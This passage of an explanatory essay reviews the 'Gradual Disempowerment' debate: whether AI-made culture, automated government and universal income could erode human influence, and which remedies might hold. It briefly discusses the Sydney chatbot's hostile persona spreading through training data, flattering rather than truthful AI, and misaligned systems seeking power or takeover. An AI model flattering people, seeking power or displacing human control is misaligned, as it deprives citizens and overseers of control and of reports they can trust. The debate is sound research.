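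Until now, every idea has needed living people to remember, repeat and teach it. A sect that forbids its members to have children lasts only while it can find converts, and a community whose customs ruin its harvests tends to lose out to its neighbours. Ideas that badly damage the people who hold them therefore tend to die out, which limits the harm they can do. This limit is weak, and it gives little protection to people who don't hold the ideas. An ideology that tells its followers to enslave their neighbours may persist for centuries if the followers prosper.

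AI could remove this limit by creating, spreading and eventually consuming culture. An idea might then survive because AI systems reproduce it easily, regardless of its effect on people. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then lead other companies' models, including Llama 3.1 405B, into similar behaviour. The harm was small. People did much of the spreading because Sydney fascinated them, so the episode shows that AI systems can help to preserve a cultural pattern, but not that one can flourish without human interest.

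Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI could produce new forms of manipulation faster than people learn to resist them. People have become warier of spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media, but only slowly. In a milder outcome, human art could flourish while people had less and less effect on how culture as a whole developed. This would resemble the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but whose communities have little influence over the states around them.

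### Who chooses what people want

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that cultures have had to keep people alive and productive, and that AI could remove this constraint, but argues that people would still decide which culture succeeds as long as they have most of the money. AI systems might produce nearly all films, news and advice, but they would do so for human customers. People who fell for harmful content would visibly do badly and lose status, while others would copy those who were flourishing. An ideology in favour of human extinction would also have to overcome a strong instinct to stay alive. Davidson adds that very anti-human cultures become much more plausible if people have already lost their wealth and legal protection.

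Kulveit replies that this treats people's preferences as if they came from outside culture. Economists often take what consumers want as given, but culture largely forms those wants. Whoever produces most of the culture can therefore change what people choose to buy. Influence also does not always depend on wealth. Kulveit claims that people in India and Pakistan who run anonymous social media accounts have influenced Elon Musk's thinking, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than they are.

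Davidson answers that people will still control this influence on their preferences because they will own the AI systems that produce culture. Someone replying for Kulveit points out that people already run clickbait businesses. Shareholders in such a business may want only the profit, and need not believe or even read what its AI systems produce. Owners therefore have legal control over each producer, but no one controls the culture that the producers create together.

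Another participant in the discussion gave a better reason for hope. The French court read Voltaire even though he was hostile to it, perhaps because few writers who flattered the aristocracy were as witty. Advanced AI would make wit abundant, so groups that favour human control might make their content as engaging as everything else, even if they funded only 1% of all content. People could then choose it if they found its message more appealing.

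This helps only if people still find that message appealing, which is disputed. Davidson's argument works best against ideas that cause obvious pain, poverty or death, because people dislike these in almost any culture. It works less well against the idea that handing decisions to AI is sensible and modern. People who accepted that idea might be comfortable, admired and worth copying, so neither their own discomfort nor other people's example would give them a reason to abandon it.

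## Whether deliberate control could last without the need for people

The third of the six claims is that explicit alignment would weaken if machines came to do nearly all the work, including the fighting and the paperwork. This would happen even though people still had votes, laws, property titles and public office, and perhaps intent-aligned AI, meaning AI systems that do what their developers or users want. Strikes and mutinies would clearly lose force, since they work by withholding labor. Voting doesn't work that way, so the argument needs a separate reason to think that elections would stop working while officials still counted the ballots.

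### Elections that decide less

Kulveit and colleagues expect that democratic controls could survive in form only. Parliaments would still pass laws, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. A committee can question a human official, but an AI system's reasoning might be too complex to examine this way, or people might be able to review it only with the help of more AI. An oversight board could keep meeting for years with hardly any effect on policy.

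But people can rely on advice and still keep control, as ministers do when they depend on civil servants who know far more than them. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson thinks that handing most government decisions to well-aligned AI would be an improvement, and compares keeping them in human hands to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment", told 80,000 Hours that AI advisers would probably help politicians represent voters better in the short run. Reliance on AI therefore becomes a problem only if something pushes policy away from what voters want.

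Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government that no longer depends on its citizens loses less by withdrawing a civil liberty. Duvenaud gives the example of Canada's Covid lockdowns. Duvenaud thinks public-health officials would probably have preferred longer ones, but the government needed people back at work. The example is suggestive at best, since Canadians also protested against the Covid rules, and it's hard to tell which pressure mattered more.

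Duvenaud also expects candidates to promise to protect jobs or keep humans in the loop, then discover in office that they have no workable way to slow automation. Voters could replace them, but their successors would fail in the same way. Elections would still work as the law requires, but competition with other countries would have removed the option voters wanted.

### When the state pays everyone

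If wages disappear, the state could tax AI companies and pay people an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would shift the burden of keeping the economy aligned onto the state. At present, a government needs its citizens' taxes, and most people of working age can live without its payments. If AI companies supplied the revenue, citizens would depend on the government for income while it needed very little from them, which would give the state leverage over citizens and remove their economic leverage over it.

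Other fixes have the same weakness. A state that protects people from manipulative AI-made media must decide what they may see, and it can use that power to protect itself. Giving voters more direct power over the state might prevent this, but it would also give more influence over the state to whatever shapes voters' opinions, which by then might be mostly AI.

Davidson sketches a scheme in which the state would use taxes on AI to give everyone some capital, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income that did not depend on a new decision to redistribute money every year. Unlike Norway's oil fund, which belongs to the state, these investments would belong to individuals, so a hostile government would have to confiscate them rather than just cut a budget. The state would still have to enforce the ownership, but taking everyone's property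 at once would be much more visible than letting a benefit fall behind inflation.

Duvenaud gives a gloomier account of politics under a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Today, someone who wants more money can retrain, move or start a business. If the payment were everyone's only income, the only way to get more would be to persuade the government to pay your group more. With plenty of free time, many people would become full-time activists. The total might grow with the AI economy, but nothing people did would make it grow faster, so one group's gain would come at another's expense. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that this would also make people less tolerant. The government would have to judge which ways of life deserved support, and a neighbour who argued well for his own would threaten your income.

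A government facing constant agitation would be tempted to restrict protest, and it would no longer need to let people move freely so they could get to work. During the pandemic, Canadian truckers opposed to a vaccine rule drove to the capital, parked there and honked for weeks. Duvenaud points out that nobody will have a big truck in an automated economy, so people could not protest this way.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, noticed a tension, because people would lose their political power by using it so energetically. Duvenaud agreed that this was the mechanism. The story is coherent but depends heavily on how the payment works. If the law gave everyone an equal share of AI tax revenue, groups would have much less to fight over, and all of them would want a larger total. Pensioners are a partial comparison. They live largely on transfers in many countries and vote in great numbers, and democracies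 have responded by courting them. But the workers who pay for those pensions expect to draw one later, while the companies paying for a basic income would not expect to receive it.

### Would anyone still be in charge?

Davidson largely accepts that ordinary citizens could lose their influence in this way, but disputes that everyone would. A few dozen people lead the United States, China and the main AI companies. If developers have solved alignment, these leaders can have truthful, superhuman advisers, who would tell them that they will lose power themselves if they continue on their present course. They are few enough to negotiate, and they deal with one another repeatedly, so anyone who breaks an agreement risks losing the benefits of later ones. Davidson suggests that, in the worst case, they could sit in a bunker while their AI delegates compete, then take control of whatever the delegates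 had won.

This reasoning lies behind Davidson's guess, mentioned earlier, that the disempowerment of everyone is about ten times less likely than the more familiar dangers. Davidson based the number on intuition rather than calculation, and describes the post, which took a couple of days, as rough notes.

Two supporting arguments are more useful than the number. First, a gradual process gives people time to study it and respond, unlike a coup. Second, the degree of misalignment that the hypothesis seems to require may not last. Fairly well-aligned AI systems could quickly do years' worth of alignment research and make their successors better aligned. Systems too misaligned to do this research honestly might well be seeking power themselves, in which case the danger is the familiar one of an AI takeover. Gradual disempowerment would be a distinct problem only for systems between these two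 levels of alignment.

Davidson also tried to argue the opposite case and found it more convincing than expected. Companies might choose not to make truthful AI even if they could, because customers prefer flattery and honest answers would embarrass the companies. Executives might come to believe that the flattering systems were truthful, and then nobody would receive the warning. Davidson still thinks this is unlikely on a large scale, since AI has to be accurate wherever people can check it, and employees would have good reasons to want an honest version for themselves.

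Duvenaud warns that governments are unlikely to let citizens use AI that would help them organise effective anti-government protests, so the public may get restricted versions while the state keeps the full ones. This is plausible, but it supports Davidson's conclusion more than Kulveit's, because the people running the government would still have good AI advice.

The difference may matter little to most people. Duvenaud would be very afraid of a human dictator who did not need human citizens, and much less afraid of a machine government that did need them. If Davidson's objection succeeds, it shows that the sixth claim doesn't hold for humanity as a group. It doesn't show that votes and laws would keep protecting the public, and Davidson doesn't argue that they would.

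### Whom government AI would obey

In a comment on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit replied with a dilemma about whom the AI would be loyal to if the US government ran on it. If the AI is loyal to the government as an institution, no official has real power and people merely approve what it decides. If it is loyal to the president, the republic has become a personal dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist. Kulveit adds that the first case is less strange than it sounds, because the person nominally in charge of a large organisation often serves it more than directs it.

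Davidson asked why officials would let an AI system become loyal to the institution rather than to them, when they could see this coming and change its goals. Davidson also asked why an AI system that did serve the state would not protect the state's people, since that is one of the state's formal goals.

Suppose a new president orders an AI-run tax agency to audit political opponents. A system loyal to the president obeys. A system loyal to the agency refuses, but it also refuses a lawful reform that would shrink the agency. Kulveit's dilemma leaves out a third design, modelled on a good civil servant, in which the AI carries out lawful orders from whoever holds office, rejects unlawful ones and answers to the new officeholder after an election. This design runs into the same difficulty when people disagree about what is lawful. If the AI settles the question, the institution is governing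 itself again. If human judges settle it, people keep control only as long as the AI accepts their rulings and nobody else can rewrite its instructions.

### What happened to the kings

Kulveit's tax authority example is part of a larger historical model, the British monarchy, whose kings lost power but kept their title. Duvenaud says this happened very gradually as the important discussions moved into Parliament and the press.

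The participant who objected that kings lost their powers through bloodshed was thinking of cases like Charles I, who defied Parliament and was beheaded. James II also defied Parliament, and his opponents replaced him with a king who accepted limits on royal power. Americans broke away by force over unpopular taxes, and the French executed Louis XVI. British kings quietly gave up most of their remaining powers only after these events. On this account, the proper comparison would be AI systems violently taking over some countries, after which the rest surrender.

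The objection is right about the decisive moments. The later, quieter stage still shows that a title can long outlive the power that came with it, which is enough to support Kulveit's doubt that formal office guarantees control. But kings lost power to other people who wanted it and took it, and who could do so partly because kings needed their money and soldiers, as in Tilly's account of European states. Intent-aligned AI, by assumption, is not trying to take anything. A ruler with machines for an army and AI companies for a tax base would also not depend on other people as the kings did. The history therefore fits Davidson's forecast of concentrated power at least as well as it fits Kulveit's.

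Another participant noted that medieval kings were never as powerful as their titles implied. Landowners and nobles supported the crown because it settled their disputes without war, and they could remove a king who became too unpopular, so in this account too, the king's position depended on being useful to others.

### Leaders who see the danger and fail to stop it

David Krueger, another co-author of "Gradual Disempowerment", replied to Davidson's point about coordination that leaders can all prefer a deal and still fail to reach one, because there may be no obviously correct way to divide the gains. Some may also knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a century of wealth and power after which they no longer control their AI. Each leader who does so gains strength in the short term, which pushes more far-sighted leaders to do the same to stay competitive.

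Davidson replied that this still sounds like misalignment, since a leader could hand over to an AI that kept serving the leader's interests. Krueger denied that it was misalignment, but also described a deeper worry, that safe systems will perform much worse than unsafe ones. Competition might then stop developers from aligning AI even if they knew how. Much of the disagreement arises because Davidson mostly asks what happens if leaders actually have aligned AI, while Krueger doubts that they would have it even if the technical problem were solved.

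The number of parties that must agree also matters. Davidson's optimistic case has a handful of leaders, but the pessimistic scenario in the same post has about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs and hundreds of influential people. Verification is also an obstacle, because one country's AI could confirm that another's will keep a promise only by inspecting its training data and code, and neither government would let a rival's system do that. Duvenaud mentions a game-theoretic reply to MacInnes' work on competition between states, in which two rival powers can settle into a stable arrangement and still spend heavily on welfare. He told 80,000 Hours that AI should eventually make agreements easier to reach and enforce, while human influence declines over the same period. If the agreements come too late, people will no longer have enough influence to write them.

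### Resistance from below

Davidson and Krueger's arguments concern leaders, while Jedlička's August 2026 critique focuses more on everyone else. Jedlička finds that the scenario leaves out feedback such as mass movements, open conflict and political backlash, any of which could slow or reverse the process. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's displaced workers are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička imagines a bloc of people who live off the AI industry opposed by a bloc of those it has displaced.

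Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point when the expectation of very advanced AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect AI. A forecast of disempowerment could then prevent the outcome it predicts by frightening people into action. Countries with different institutions would also react differently, which makes a global and permanent loss of influence less likely.

The historical cases show that people resist, but the critique depends on that resistance being effective. Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had only short-lived direct effects, and that a failed revolt can entrench the existing order. Jedlička also accepts that disempowerment might proceed for a long time, much as Kulveit and colleagues describe, before unrest interrupted it. This concession is serious because workers lose leverage during the delay. Hollywood's writers, another of Jedlička's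 examples, could demand rules on AI in 2023 because studios still needed scripts from them.

Votes do not depend on economic leverage in the way strikes do, so people might still be able to resist by voting after strikes had stopped working. But today's voters are also workers, taxpayers and customers, so past elections cannot show how much their votes would count if they were none of these.

### What the remedies rely on

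Kulveit and colleagues group their proposals by purpose: measuring the problem, limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's influence, and working out how to align a whole civilisation. Grouping the main remedies by what makes them effective shows more clearly which would still work under full automation.

| Remedy | What gives it force | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Faster democratic processes | Law | A government that ignores the results |
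| AI delegates that argue for a person's interests | Law and officials' willingness to listen | Limits on what citizens' AI may do |
| Taxes on AI revenue | Law | Lobbying, or companies moving abroad |
| Market intermediaries | Customers' pooled spending | Customers losing their income |
| Required human roles | A need that the law creates | Repeal, or approval that becomes a formality |
| Technology that complements workers | Employers' need for people | AI that learns the remaining tasks |

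The market intermediaries come from *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a proposal to align AI systems and institutions together, which Duvenaud also co-wrote. An AI agent would bargain for thousands of customers at once and pay suppliers according to how much those customers' lives improved by their own standards. A gym, for instance, would earn money when its members stayed fit and energetic, not simply by collecting fees. This is explicit alignment, because people would be steering the market on purpose. But the agent could bargain only because suppliers wanted its clients' money, so it would help consumers use their power more intelligently without making that power last longer.

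To make democracy faster, Edelman and colleagues suggest AI representatives that work out what their constituents would want in a new situation. The proposal builds on a method in which a language model interviews people about what they pay attention to when they make a difficult choice. Participants then judge which of two values is wiser in a given case, and their answers form a map of the group's values. In a trial with a representative sample of Americans, 89% considered the process and its result fair, even if their own value had not won. This is encouraging about legitimacy, but a survey can't show whether a government would obey such a map, which is the central question in the dispute.

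A law can create a need for people by requiring them to fill certain roles. If a person must approve every large loan, for example, banks need people to approve loans, and those people can refuse. This gives people some leverage, but only while legislators keep the law. Technology that complements workers creates a need for them that legislators cannot repeal, although the wage curve described earlier suggests that this need may be temporary. How to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence is an open research question, according to Kulveit and colleagues.

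Kulveit and colleagues also accept that limits on AI, such as mandatory oversight or a ban on AI systems owning assets, would often mean giving up real benefits, and that the larger the sacrifice, the harder companies would try to get round the rules. If only some countries adopted such limits, the strongest economies might end up being those whose people had the least power. They therefore regard these limits mostly as stopgaps that would need international coordination to work well.

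Kulveit and colleagues want governments and researchers to track the change as it happens. Their economic measures include AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital, the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest measuring how much widely consumed content is created by people. For politics, they suggest measuring the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether citizens can still understand it. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that Deger Turan, a co-author who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, was working with others on a "Gradual Disempowerment Index".

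Most of these numbers would measure how much AI does, which is easier to count than how much people influence it. A ministry could follow voters closely while using AI for all its drafting, or ignore them while employing human clerks. The proposed measure most relevant to the dispute is how far democratic mechanisms still change outcomes. It is also among the hardest to build, because researchers would have to define what a group of people wants and estimate what would have happened if the group had wanted something else. Duvenaud says such measures generally require both steps.
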